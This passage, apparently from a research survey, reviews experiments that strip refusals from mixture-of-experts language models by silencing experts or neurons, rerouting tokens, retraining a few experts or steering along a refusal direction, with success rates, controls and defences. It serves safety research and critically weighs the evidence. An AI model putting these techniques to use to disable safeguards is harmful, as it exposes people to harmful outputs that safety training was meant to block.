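Five studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether refusal in MoE models depends on a small set of experts. In most of them, researchers run contrasting text, such as harmful and harmless requests, through a model and record which experts process each token. They then switch off the experts whose use differs most, or force the router towards others, and count how often the model still refuses. Refusals could fall because this removed a safeguard, or because it damaged the model so badly that it does nothing reliably. Telling these apart requires testing the model's other abilities and running a control with randomly chosen experts.

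Switching off an expert also changes which other experts run, because the router selects the next-highest-scoring expert instead. In the earlier example, a layer keeps two of its four experts and weights them 0.73 and 0.27. If the top expert is blocked, the second expert's weight rises to 0.73, and the third expert, which did not run before, gets 0.27. Later layers then receive a different vector and may select different experts. If refusals disappear after such a change, they depended in some way on the original computation, but the blocked expert is not necessarily where the model "stores" them.

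### Switching off whole experts

*SAFEX* (2025) reports the smallest intervention. It compares the experts used for plain harmful requests with those used for jailbreak versions of the same requests. The researchers reasoned that experts used heavily for both versions probably recognise harmful content, while those used heavily only for the plain version probably help produce the refusal. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found 12 experts of the second kind among 6,144 and switched them off. Refusals fell from 93.6% to 71.6% of requests, a drop of 22 percentage points that the abstract gives as 22%. In three other MoE models, switching off between two and five experts lowered refusals by 20 to 22 points.

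Twelve experts are 0.2% of the total, but the researchers chose them because they were used often. The model runs each token through 384 experts, eight in each of 48 layers. If all 12 ran on a typical token, they would be about 3% of the experts that processed it. The model still refused seven in ten requests, so most of its refusals did not depend on these experts.

*SAFEX* has no control with randomly chosen experts and does not test other abilities. It counts refusals but does not check whether the other responses are harmful. The closest thing to a control is a set of 15 experts that the team picked with a simpler method. Switching those off lowered refusals by only 7 points, which suggests that the choice of experts mattered.

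te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *Large Language Lobotomy*, object to selecting experts by how often they run. A general-purpose expert may run on almost every request and contribute little to refusals, while a rarely used one may be decisive. They paired 390 harmful requests with harmless twins in nearly the same words, then trained a small classifier to tell the two apart from the sequence of experts alone. It was right for 93% of the prompts held back for testing. They worked out which experts the classifier relied on most and silenced these one after another, until the model either complied or became incoherent. The average attack success rate on eight models rose from 7.3% to 70.4%. Silencing the same number of random experts gave 16.9%.

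This is good evidence that the choice of experts matters, but weaker evidence that refusal depends on only a few of them. On average, the team silenced 19.5% of a model's experts to reach the highest success rate. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this took about 700 experts, compared with 12 in *SAFEX*. In Mixtral 8x7B, it took almost half. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, the output degraded badly before most refusals had disappeared, and the success rate rose no higher than 29.4%.

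The 70.4% success rate also depends on adjusting the number of silenced experts for each request. Some requests got a harmful answer after a little silencing, a harmless one after slightly more, and gibberish after that. When the team silenced a fixed share of the identified experts for every request, success averaged only 37%, even with the best of the three shares they tried for each model. Like repeated sampling, the adaptive method gives the attacker many chances at each request.

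The random control also has a weakness. A randomly chosen expert may hardly ever run, so silencing it changes little. The classifier's scores, by contrast, add up over every token an expert processes, so they tend to favour experts that run often. A stricter control would silence random experts that run equally often. The twins also differ in topic as well as harmfulness, as with a request about bombs and one about cakes, so it is unclear whether differences in routing reflect harmfulness or topic. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) cites evidence that routing mostly follows topic.

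### Disabling neurons inside the experts

Wu and colleagues' method, GateBreaker, intervenes more finely by switching off individual neurons within experts. An expert is a small network, and its neurons are the individual values it computes before combining them into an output. GateBreaker first finds the experts that run most often on harmful requests. In those experts and any shared experts, it then finds the neurons that are much more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and sets them to zero. It does not change the router, so a harmful request still reaches its usual experts in the layer where the change is made, but their output is different.

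In GateBreaker, disabling an average of 2.6% of the neurons in the targeted layers raised the success rate on eight models from 7.4% to 64.9%. Disabling the same number of neurons at random across all experts left it at 7.8%, and disabling random neurons inside the same selected experts raised it to only 11.8%. The second control accounts for much of the difference between busy and idle experts, and makes GateBreaker the best-controlled of the five studies. The effect also grew steadily with the strength of the intervention. Weakening the chosen neurons by 35% gave a success rate of 22.4%, and weakening them by 65% gave 45.0%.

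The table shows these results alongside those of te Lintelo and colleagues, who tested the same eight models on a partly different set of requests. The neuron control is the stricter one.

| Model | Total parameters | ASR, chosen neurons disabled | ASR, random neurons in the same experts | ASR, chosen experts silenced | ASR, random experts silenced | Share of experts silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
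| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 14.3 billion | 57.8% | 7.3% | 68.4% | 13.1% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 16.4 billion | 53.6% | 18.5% | 76.9% | 29.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 80.2% | 1.6% | 86.3% | 15.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 56.9% | 0.6% | 67.2% | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 41.9 billion | 56.5% | 0.6% | 29.4% | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 64.2% | 16.3% | 83.1% | 34.7% | 47.7% |
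| Pangu Pro MoE | 72 billion | 73.1% | 21.1% | 70.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 80.4 billion | 76.9% | 28.4% | 81.3% | 24.0% | 13.6% |
| Average | | 64.9% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 16.9% | 19.5% |

In Phi-3.5-MoE, removing selected neurons works better than removing whole experts. The experts apparently combine refusal with general language ability, so removing them destroys both, while removing selected neurons bypasses more than half of the refusals.

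Wu and colleagues doubt that a dedicated "safety expert" exists. When they compared the routing of harmful and harmless requests in two models, the experts that ran most often on one kind also ran often on the other. Widening the set of experts in which GateBreaker looked for neurons raised the average success rate from 37.0% to 64.9%. Disabling neurons in only the first half of each model's layers gave 40.8%. These results suggest that the small fraction of neurons with a large effect is spread across many experts and layers.

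Some of these neurons are in shared experts, which process every token and are present in four of the eight models. In those four, disabling neurons only in the shared experts gave an average success rate of 36.6%, compared with 38.8% for the routed experts alone and 65.3% for both. In Pangu Pro MoE, a Huawei model, the success rate was about twice as high for the shared experts (50.2%) as for the routed ones (24.9%). In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, it was higher for the routed experts (48.6%) than for the shared ones (14.1%). A shared expert works much like the feed-forward network of a dense model, so this part of the vulnerability has little to do with sparse routing.

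The two methods also give conflicting evidence about where refusal is located. Te Lintelo and colleagues silenced only routed experts in Pangu Pro MoE and succeeded on 70.3% of requests, while GateBreaker reached 24.9% by disabling neurons in routed experts. Both results can be correct if refusal depends on several parts working together, since disrupting any one of them enough could then stop it. But neither method reliably identifies which experts are responsible.

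### Reuse on sibling models

Developers and hobbyists often fine-tune an open-weight model for a particular purpose, which produces a family of siblings with the same structure and similar weights. Wu and colleagues took the neurons they had found in one model and disabled the neurons in the same positions in its siblings, without analysing these first. Across eight siblings, the reported average success rate rose from 17.9% to 67.7%. (A table in the paper prints the second figure as 66.1%, but the eight individual results average 67.9%, close to the 67.7% in the abstract.)

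The average includes a coding model that already answered 88.9% of harmful requests before the intervention, presumably because fine-tuning had weakened its tendency to refuse. Excluding that model, the intervention raised the average from about 7% to 65%. The increase varied among the sibling models. Three versions of gpt-oss-20b, adapted for mathematics, marketing and Italian, went from answering under 1% of harmful requests to answering between 73% and 84%, while a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B rose only from 6.1% to 32.3%.

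The method also transferred between vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Using neurons identified in one of Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL models raised the success rate on two reasoning models in the same family from 16.8% to 54.0% and from 10.8% to 57.8%. The harmful requests in these tests were images of text.

These results are evidence that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the neurons involved in refusal in place. They are not evidence of transfer between unrelated models, because neurons in the same position correspond only if both models descend from the same weights. A model from another family, or a larger one from the same family, has no corresponding neuron to disable. The attack is also of limited practical use, since anyone able to disable neurons in a sibling model could usually analyse that model directly.

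### Steering the router

Other researchers leave every expert intact and change only which ones run. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, compare responses instead of requests. They give a model the same harmful question followed once by a refusal and once by a harmful answer, and measure how often each expert runs on the tokens of the response:

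difference = (share of refusal tokens using the expert) − (share of harmful-answer tokens using the expert)

SteerMoE scores each expert by the share of refusal tokens it runs on minus the share of harmful-answer tokens it runs on. An expert with shares of 30% and 10% scores 0.2. To make a model less safe, the method suppresses experts with high scores and promotes those with strongly negative ones. Doing the reverse should make the model safer.

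Steering worked in both directions: on one set of 100 harmful instructions, the share of Mixtral's responses that a classifier judged safe fell from 66% to 25% with unsafe steering and rose to 80% with safe steering. The models still answered every question in a set of harmless ones with alarming wording. Random damage could reduce refusals, but it would be unlikely to increase refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. This partly makes up for the lack of a random-expert control in the main results.

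On models with stronger safety training, steering did little by itself. It reduced the share of safe responses from gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b, only from 100% to 90% on 50 harmful requests. A well-known persona prompt alone had no effect on this model. Combining the two made it answer all 50 requests harmfully. Phi-3.5-MoE gave safe responses over 90% of the time with either method alone, but 0% of the time with both. The most likely explanation is that these models have more than one process leading to a refusal, and that each can compensate for the loss of another. An evaluation that tests attacks one at a time would miss this vulnerability to combined attacks.

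Because refusals and harmful answers use different words, comparing them may only identify the experts that handle apologies. Suppressing those experts could work by making the usual opening of a refusal harder to produce. SteerMoE would then be another way to exploit safety training that affects only the first few tokens.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, try random changes to the routing in each layer and measure how much these can raise the probability that the model begins its response with an agreeable word. They then change the routing in the most sensitive layers, keeping the best of many random choices, and call the result an "unsafe route". The method doesn't involve comparing prompts or responses, and it leaves the model's weights and the number of experts it runs unchanged.

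A single route applied to every request, with routing changed in five layers, raised the jailbreak success rate on DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 15% to 79%. Random changes to five randomly chosen layers gave only 24%. A route derived from a different set of harmful requests still reached 69%, so a route can also work on requests that were not used to find it. Across four models, the average success rate rose from 16% to 55%. One of them, Mixtral, started at 40%, so it was not refusing reliably even before its routing was changed.

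A more thorough search, which chooses experts separately for each token and layer, reached an average success rate of 90%. On OLMoE-1B-7B, which had refused every request, it reached 86%. But a typical request to DeepSeek-V2-Lite involves about 560 routing decisions, each with some 75 million possible sets of experts, and the search can restart if a judge finds the response harmless. With so many options, finding a combination that produces a harmful answer is weak evidence of how refusal is usually distributed across experts. A comparable search over a dense model's activations might do as well.

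Jiang and colleagues suggest that unsafe routes exist because safety training reaches some experts much more than others. Their experiments are consistent with this but do not test it, and they leave training more experts on safety examples to future work. They also warn that harmful rerouting could happen by accident. Random changes to DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised success on another set of requests from 2% to between 14% and 20%. Accidental changes are a realistic concern for companies that run fewer experts per token to save computation. *SafeStart* (2026) examines how this practice reduces safety.

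The studies disagree on which layers matter most. Fayyaz and colleagues find the relevant experts mainly in the middle layers. Te Lintelo and colleagues find the same in some models, but in others the experts are spread fairly evenly across layers. Jiang and colleagues find that Mixtral is most sensitive in its early layers.

### How much ability the models lose

Wu et al. and te Lintelo et al. both gave their altered models five standard tests covering grammar, inference, pronouns and school science. Average scores fell by 2 to 7 points under GateBreaker. After expert silencing, they fell by 1 to 7 points on four tests and rose by 2.5 points on the other. Scores would have fallen much further if the models had broken down, so these results support the view that refusal is at least partly separable from general ability.

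Some individual test scores changed much more than the averages. Silencing experts in gpt-oss-20b reduced its score on a science test from 82.0% to 64.8% but raised its score on an inference test from 56.3% to 75.8%, and these changes nearly cancel out in the reported average. GateBreaker lowered DeepSeek-MoE-16B's score on the grammar test from 75.1% to 51.3%. Some starting scores are also suspect. Wu and colleagues report 13.0% for Phi-3.5-MoE on a pronoun test with two possible answers, where guessing should give about 50%, while te Lintelo and colleagues measured 76.2% for the same model on the same test. The lower score probably reflects answers in the wrong format, so the fact that it didn't change under GateBreaker doesn't show that the model kept its ability.

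Neither team measured the jailbreak tax. Their main judge, Llama Guard, classifies a response as safe or unsafe but does not grade its usefulness. People then removed gibberish, but a fluent answer with the crucial steps wrong would still count as a success. The success rates are therefore best read as how often the models answered instead of refusing, at least until researchers repeat Nikolić and colleagues' arithmetic experiment with silenced experts, which they could do.

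### Whether dense models would do better

None of the five studies disables the same share of feed-forward neurons in a dense model and an MoE model with the same safety training, which is the comparison needed to show that sparse design weakens refusals. *SAFEX* instead compares the two designs using jailbreak prompts, which lowered the refusal rate of the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B by 48.4 points and that of the dense Qwen3-32B by 27.8. The dense model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, and the two may differ in training, so this single pair cannot isolate the effect of sparse routing.

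Dense models have similar weaknesses. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which disabling a few safety-related neurons sharply raised attack success. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from dense Llama 2 and Qwen models and, without a system prompt, got attack success rates in the same range as the MoE results in this section, although the requests and judges differ. In both designs, safety training seems to leave refusals dependent on a small part of the computation. Experts are a convenient unit for an attacker to switch off, but the evidence does not establish that they increase this dependence.

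Attacks that ignore the experts can work as well as those that target them. Jiang and colleagues ran several methods on their four MoE models. SteerMoE succeeded on an average of 50% of requests and the *SAFEX* method on 31%. An attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt, without access to the target's internals, succeeded on 47%. Suppressing a single attention component raised the success rate from 40% to 67% on Mixtral and from 7% to 33% on Qwen1.5-MoE, but lowered it from 15% to zero on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In some MoE models, then, at least part of what sustains refusals lies outside the experts, in attention, which works the same way in dense models.

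### Access and size

All these interventions require control of the model while it runs, which website and API users do not have. People who host a model themselves can already fine-tune its refusals away, and te Lintelo and colleagues accept that their method therefore adds little risk. Its main advantage is that it needs no retraining. Like Wu and colleagues, they also propose using an open-weight model to design prompts that avoid its safety-related experts, then sending those prompts to a closed model, but neither team tested this.

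The eight models in the table have between 14 and 80 billion total parameters. The largest model in any of the five studies is gpt-oss-120b, on which GateBreaker raised the success rate from 1.3% to 69.0%. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 35 times the size of the largest model that te Lintelo and colleagues tested. The computation required would not by itself prevent experiments on much larger models. Jiang and colleagues estimate that finding an unsafe route in DeepSeek V3 would take about four times as much computation as in Mixtral, because the computation grows with the number of active parameters and layers and hardly depends on total parameters.

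The results of such experiments are harder to predict. Models in the table with more experts tended to need a smaller share of them silenced. The share was 47.7% of Mixtral's 256 experts (counted across all layers), 8.7% of Pangu Pro MoE's 3,072, and 11.4% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144. Smaller and more numerous experts may let an attacker remove refusals more precisely. But the number silenced rose from about 120 in Mixtral to 700 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The eight models, from seven developers, also differ in too many other ways to support a forecast for one with 896 experts in a layer.

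## Experiments on whether routing or expert content carries refusal

Many experiments on switching off experts started from the idea that the router sends harmful requests to experts that help produce refusals. A competing explanation is that the router distributes tokens mainly by topic, so a question about explosives reaches much the same experts whether a quarry engineer or a bomber asks it. Under this explanation, refusal arises from the computations of those experts, the shared experts and the attention layers.

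If routing carries refusal, a developer could protect a model by keeping its routing stable, but if the experts' content carries it, an attacker could get around that defence by changing the experts and leaving the routing alone. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that the experts' content carries refusal.

### What the router responds to

"Topic" is a loose word for what a router reads. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that because the router only multiplies a token's vector, x, by a matrix, R, tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores, whatever they are about. If some earlier computation adds a signal v to the vector, the scores change by R·v:

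R(x + v) = Rx + Rv

R has one row per expert, so the scores of a router with eight experts depend on at most eight independent directions. Mixtral 8x7B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, which leaves at least 4,088 independent directions that do not affect its router's scores. A signal marking a request as harmful could lie along either kind of direction, so the architecture is compatible with both accounts.

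The evidence that routing follows topic is mixed. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated an analysis of Mixtral on a newer model and found that most experts were not used much more for one source of text than for another. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined neurons inside the experts of six models, selecting the 6.25% in each layer that contributed most to a given domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains. The neurons were in experts that handled several domains, but the router sent those experts somewhat more text from the domains whose neurons they contained.

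Zhou and colleagues also found that post-training hardly changed which neurons mattered most. The rankings at successive checkpoints correlated at 0.997 to 0.998 during post-training, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 during pretraining. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that post-training makes only local adjustments. However, Zhou and colleagues measured importance on ordinary text, and a change in a few neurons could alter refusals without noticeably changing the overall ranking.

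Some experts also have narrow functions that don't depend on topic. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in the deeper layers of OLMoE-1B-7B that perform operations such as closing brackets in mathematical notation. An expert that helped produce the stock wording of refusals would fit this pattern, and it could exist even if routing elsewhere in the model is based on topic.

### Three comparisons of routing

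Zhang and colleagues compared routing in three ways. They paired the same harmful request with a refusal and with a compliant answer, ran each pair through a model, and recorded the routing of the response. They also took harmless coding and translation requests and added an instruction to refuse. Finally, they rewrote harmful requests to remove the harmful aim but keep the topic and sentence structure. For example, they changed a request for help hacking a government database into one about protecting it.

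One of their measures is the number of experts that two texts have in common among the eight most heavily used in each layer. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of routing weights, p and q, which compares each set with their average, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the weights are identical. With base-2 logarithms, a change from a 70/30 split between two experts to a 30/70 split gives about 0.49.

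| Comparison | Experts in common (of 8) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b: refusal and compliance, same request | 7.92 | 0.043 |
| gpt-oss-20b: refusals of different requests | 5.34 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B: refusal and compliance, same request | 7.18 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B: refusals of different requests | 6.71 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2: refusal and compliance, same request | 7.84 | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V2: refusals of different requests | 5.79 | 0.031 |
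| Coding requests with and without an instruction to refuse | 7.04 | 0.010 |
| Translation requests with and without an instruction to refuse | 7.68 | 0.035 |
| Coding and translation requests, both with the instruction | 2.93 | 0.338 |
| Harmful requests and harmless rewrites | not reported | 0.101 |
| Random pairs of harmful requests | not reported | 0.236 |
| Random pairs of harmless requests | not reported | 0.228 |

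In every comparison, changing the request altered the routing more than changing the response or the intent did. This is good evidence that refusal does not require a wholesale switch to different experts.

These measures are weaker evidence against the existence of a small group of refusal experts, because they average over whole layers. In Qwen3-30B, an overlap of 7.18 out of 8 selected experts means that an average of 0.82 differ per layer, or about 39 in total across the 48 layers. *SAFEX* lowered refusals in a model of this size by switching off only 12 experts. *RouteHijack* (2026) also compared refusals with harmful answers to identical requests, and found that most experts ran about equally often on both but a distinct minority did not.

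The contrast between coding and translation is also more extreme than it sounds, because the translation requests came from a Cherokee–English collection, and Cherokee sentences differ from Python functions in much more than topic. This detail comes from *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by most of the same team that reports the same figures. Because the teams overlap, the repeated figures are not an independent replication.

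The harmless rewrites are the most relevant comparison because they come closest to changing only the intent. Their divergence of 0.101 is more than two fifths of the divergence between random requests, so the router did respond to something that changed with the intent. It is hard to tell what that was, because the published list has only seven pairs and some of them also change the subject. One, for example, replaces adultery with courtship. Wang and colleagues also found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt do not predict the ones it uses while responding, so comparing prompts could miss a difference that appears only once the model starts to refuse.

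### Retraining a few experts

Zhang and colleagues then retrained a handful of experts in each of five MoE models to comply with harmful requests, with the router and everything else frozen. The retrained experts made up 0.12% to 0.95% of each model's parameters. To separate broken refusals from usable answers, the researchers graded success at three levels. A response met the lowest level if it was judged harmful, the next if it was also coherent, and the highest if it also scored at least 4 out of 5 for relevance and specificity.

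| Method | Judged harmful | Also coherent | Also relevant and specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.1% | not reported | not reported |
| *SAFEX* (experts switched off) | 28.9% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| SteerMoE (routing changed) | 47.1% | 26.6% | 12.9% |
| RASET (experts retrained) | 78.6% | 74.0% | 50.5% |

Almost two thirds of RASET's harmful responses met the strictest standard, compared with about a quarter for the two methods that change which experts run. This supports the team's argument that forcing tokens to unsuitable experts damages the answer along with the refusal. The strictest standard also matched human judgment best, agreeing with the majority of three raters on 94.7% of 150 responses. The middle standard agreed on only 76.7%, mostly because it counted useless responses as successes.

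Even the strictest grade does not measure whether an answer is correct. When the researchers retrained all the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 68.5% of responses passed it, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 58.3% to 15.2%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The model may have lost the ability to follow the answer format as well as the knowledge, but there is little reason to trust its specific-sounding instructions. Retraining only the selected experts left the MMLU score at 50.1%.

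A frozen router can still send tokens to different experts, because retrained experts change the vectors that later routers receive. After retraining, coding and translation requests kept about seven of their eight main experts, but harmful requests kept only 5.66. Zhang and colleagues call this robust, but it is close to the overlap they had earlier measured between refusals of *different* requests in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2 and cited as an example of changed routing. The divergence, 0.081, seems to support their claim better. Routing did change, though less than the responses did.

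Testing RASET against a defence that penalises routing changes gives better evidence. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that routing on harmful requests drifts during fine-tuning, and that greater drift goes with more harmful responses. Their defence, SafeMoE, penalises this drift. In OLMoE-1B-7B, it reduced the share of unsafe responses after harmful fine-tuning from 62% to 5%. It was much less effective against RASET, lowering the attack's success rate on the strictest measure from 61.2% to 46.2% across three models. The attack therefore kept about three quarters of its success despite the penalty.

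SafeMoE's success against ordinary fine-tuning does not prove that routing carries refusal. The router's scores are computed from vectors that earlier layers produce, so penalizing changes in the scores also discourages changes in those layers. The penalty may preserve refusals by preserving those vectors.

### Busy experts and influential experts

RASET shows that retraining a few experts can override refusal, but not that refusal was located in them. The team chose experts that ran more often on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and retraining these gave a strict success rate of 61.5% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Choosing the experts that ran most often on harmful requests, without comparing them with harmless ones, worked almost as well, at 58.5%. Retraining the same number of random experts achieved 8.2%, but this control has the same weakness as the one used by te Lintelo and colleagues,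 because many of the random experts would rarely run.

In *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) compared experts that run more on harmful prompts with experts whose router weights most affect the model's prediction of those prompts. They call the second group influential here only in the sense of that effect. In each of five MoE models, they silenced equal numbers of experts from the two groups, repeating the test with five different numbers. Silencing the second group reduced refusals more in 24 of the 25 comparisons. The effect was largest in OLMoE-1B-7B, where refusals of 100 harmful prompts fell from 34 to 9 with no incoherent responses. Silencing the experts that run more on harmful prompts increased refusals in the same model.

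In RASET's own comparison, by contrast, selecting experts by how strongly the router's scores affected refusals did worse than selecting them by use, at 43.0% against 61.5%. The two teams calculated influence differently, but the main reason for the different results may be that they did different things to the experts. Removing an existing behaviour requires experts whose absence changes the outcome. Writing in a new one requires experts that harmful requests pass through, so frequently used experts can be convenient places to overwrite refusal even if they did not produce it.

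The effects were smaller in the other four models, where refusals fell by at most 13 to 28% of their original number. Siddiky and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts shared four to seven of their ten busiest experts. A model can evidently route both kinds of prompt in largely similar ways and still have a few experts that influence refusal.

### Steering along a refusal direction

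Marbut and colleagues subtracted a refusal direction, of the kind earlier work had found in dense models, from the residual stream of three MoE models as the models responded to 100 harmful requests. They ran the test with no system prompt, with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with a longer prompt containing general safety guidelines. This steering succeeded in roughly 65 to 95% of cases, so a method designed for dense models also worked on models with sparse layers.

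To find out how much of the direction came from individual experts, the researchers forced each expert to process every token and computed a direction from its output alone. They tested these single-expert directions first at the layer and token position used for full steering, then at a location chosen by a search.

| Model | System prompt | No steering | Full steering | One expert, free location | One expert, fixed location |
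|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 10% | 94% | 73% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Short | 0% | 66% | 74% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Longer | 0% | 83% | 28% | 13% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | None | 46% | 92% | 88% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Short | 8% | 77% | 21% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Longer | 6% | 77% | 72% | 1% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | None | 64% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Short | 35% | 94% | 79% | 94% |
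| OLMoE-1B-7B | Longer | 52% | 93% | 75% | 88% |

On average, one expert's direction achieved 78% of the full success rate with a free location and 54% with a fixed one. These percentages include requests that the models answered without steering. Counting only the increase over that baseline lowers them to about 73% and 44%. At the fixed location, one expert reproduced most of the effect in OLMoE but none of it in Mixtral.

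The experiment shows that the refusal signal can be recovered from individual experts in several places, and that the best place to find it in an expert is often not the best place in the whole layer. The 78% figure does not mean that a single expert produces most refusals. Each expert's input already includes the output of earlier layers and of attention, so the expert may only pass on a refusal signal that arose elsewhere. The intervention then applies the direction found in the expert's output to the residual stream, where it affects everything downstream.

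When the intervention used one expert's direction at the fixed location, gpt-oss-20b answered 38% of requests across the three system prompts and refused 3%. Its responses to the other 59% were incoherent or evasive, and some contained reasoning that the model would normally keep out of its answer. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have put the success rate at 97%.

Safety prompts made the experts less useful for steering. Marbut and colleagues also combined the directions of all the experts a layer selects. At the fixed location, the two expert-based methods achieved on average 76% of the full success rate without a system prompt and under 50% with one. The researchers suggest that experts handle refusals learned in training, while attention handles refusals prompted by system instructions. That would explain the drop, but they did not isolate the effect of attention. OLMoE hardly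 shows the drop at the fixed location, perhaps because its refusals are weak to begin with.

Routing poorly predicted which directions were most effective. The researchers ranked experts by how much more often the router made them a token's top choice on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The correlation between this ranking and how well the experts' directions suppressed refusals in a test ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Directions from experts with large routing differences did better than directions from randomly chosen experts only in gpt-oss-20b. In Mixtral with a safety prompt, directions from the randomly chosen experts did better on average.

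This is only partial evidence against the routing account. The ranking used only the last five tokens of the prompt, not the response, and counted only the top expert for each token, although gpt-oss-20b uses four experts per token and gives them nearly equal weight. If some experts detect harm and others produce refusals, as *SAFEX* proposes, the ranking may have found mostly experts that detect harm. The free-location search for a single expert was limited to experts with large routing differences, so an unrestricted search might have recovered more than 78%.

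### Steering with the routing held fixed

Adding a direction to the residual stream can also change the routing. *RARE* tests steering while preventing this change. It removes the part of the direction that affects the router's scores, so that R·v is zero and the scores in that layer stay the same. It then corrects routing changes that reappear in later layers. This raised the average success rate on six MoE models from 14.6% to 53.3%, with gains of between 20 and 64 percentage points in every model. In a separate test on Mixtral, four existing steering methods averaged 9.5% normally and 51.8% when the researchers kept the original routing.

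Refusals can therefore disappear while the routing stays almost the same, as expected if expert content carries refusal. Some experts could still be specialised for refusal, because they might run as usual but produce different outputs when their inputs change. Zhang and colleagues accept this, writing that their routing comparisons "do not exclude behavior-associated experts".

The claim that steering needs this protection is less convincing. Marbut and colleagues left the routing free and still succeeded on 77 to 92% of requests to Mixtral. However, they changed only one layer, while *RARE* changes many, and *RARE*'s measurements on Mixtral show that disturbances to the routing persist and tend to grow through later layers. *RARE* also seems to have tuned its steering strength with the protection switched on, which would put the unprotected version at a disadvantage. Changed routing looks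 like a side effect that can spoil heavy steering and that lighter steering mostly avoids.

The success rates for *RARE* and RASET are not directly comparable either. *RARE* counts any response that a classifier judges harmful as a success, which matches the loosest of RASET's three grades. *RARE*'s steering reduced average MMLU scores from 77.8% to 67.8%, so fixed routing did not preserve all of the models' abilities.

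### Weighing the two accounts

Neither routing nor expert content alone explains refusal. RASET and *RARE* show that models often stop refusing even when their routing is preserved, so refusal can't depend entirely on sending harmful requests to special experts. Routing still matters, because changing it can alter refusal rather than just damage responses. SteerMoE made Mixtral refuse more harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and Siddiky and colleagues removed refusals without producing incoherent text.

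Weaker versions of these claims are compatible. An early layer might detect harm and add a signal to the residual stream. Later routers may respond slightly to that signal, while later experts and attention may turn it into a refusal, with each step changing the next one's input. Silencing experts, disabling neurons as GateBreaker does, retraining experts and steering the residual stream would then interrupt the same process at different points. Success at one point is weak evidence of how much the others contribute.

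Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, came closest to separating the contributions of routing and expert content. They trained OLMoE-1B-7B to resist three kinds of jailbreak, updating all its parameters, until 99 to 100% of its responses were harmless. They then made the trained model use the original model's routing while it read each prompt. The harmless share fell to between 54 and 61%, compared with 10 to 47% before training. Between half and three quarters of the improvement depended on changes in routing, and the rest must have come from changes elsewhere in the model.

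Routing mattered much less when they trained only selected experts with the routing held fixed, and adjusted the router in separate steps to keep it close to its normal behaviour. Restoring the original routing then lowered the share of harmless responses by only 4 to 6 points. Restoring the selected experts' original weights reduced that share from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts left it at 92%. Transplanting the trained experts into the original model raised its share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%.

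The location of refusal therefore seems to depend on the training method, which would help explain why studies of different models disagree. But Liang and colleagues tested safety training that they had added themselves to a model with weak refusals. The refusals that developers build into models such as gpt-oss-20b could be arranged differently.

A decisive experiment would start with two copies of an MoE model trained identically, except that only one saw safety examples. Researchers could then run one copy's expert weights with the other's routing decisions, for both the prompt and the response.

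| Routing from | Expert weights from | Prediction if routing carries refusal | Prediction if expert content carries refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained copy | Other copy | Refuses | Complies |
| Other copy | Safety-trained copy | Complies | Refuses |

The experiment would need to exchange attention and any shared experts separately, because refusal might depend on them instead. It would also need a control with random routing changes of the same size, and grading that distinguishes usable answers from broken ones. If both combinations refused only some of the time, refusal would depend on routing and expert content together, as it did after Liang and colleagues' full training of OLMoE.

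## Experiments that carry attack prompts from one model to another

Few people can run Kimi K3 on their own hardware, but anyone with a good graphics card can run a small open-weight model and search for prompts that jailbreak it. If those prompts also jailbreak much larger models, the expense of running a large model does little to protect it. Prompts are the easiest attacks to transfer because every chat model accepts text. GateBreaker, by contrast, could reuse neuron positions only between sibling models.

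Attack prompts seemed to transfer easily between models in the first large experiment, but transfer was erratic in later ones. Researchers have since tried to measure when it happens, mostly on dense models.

### Suffixes that seemed to work everywhere

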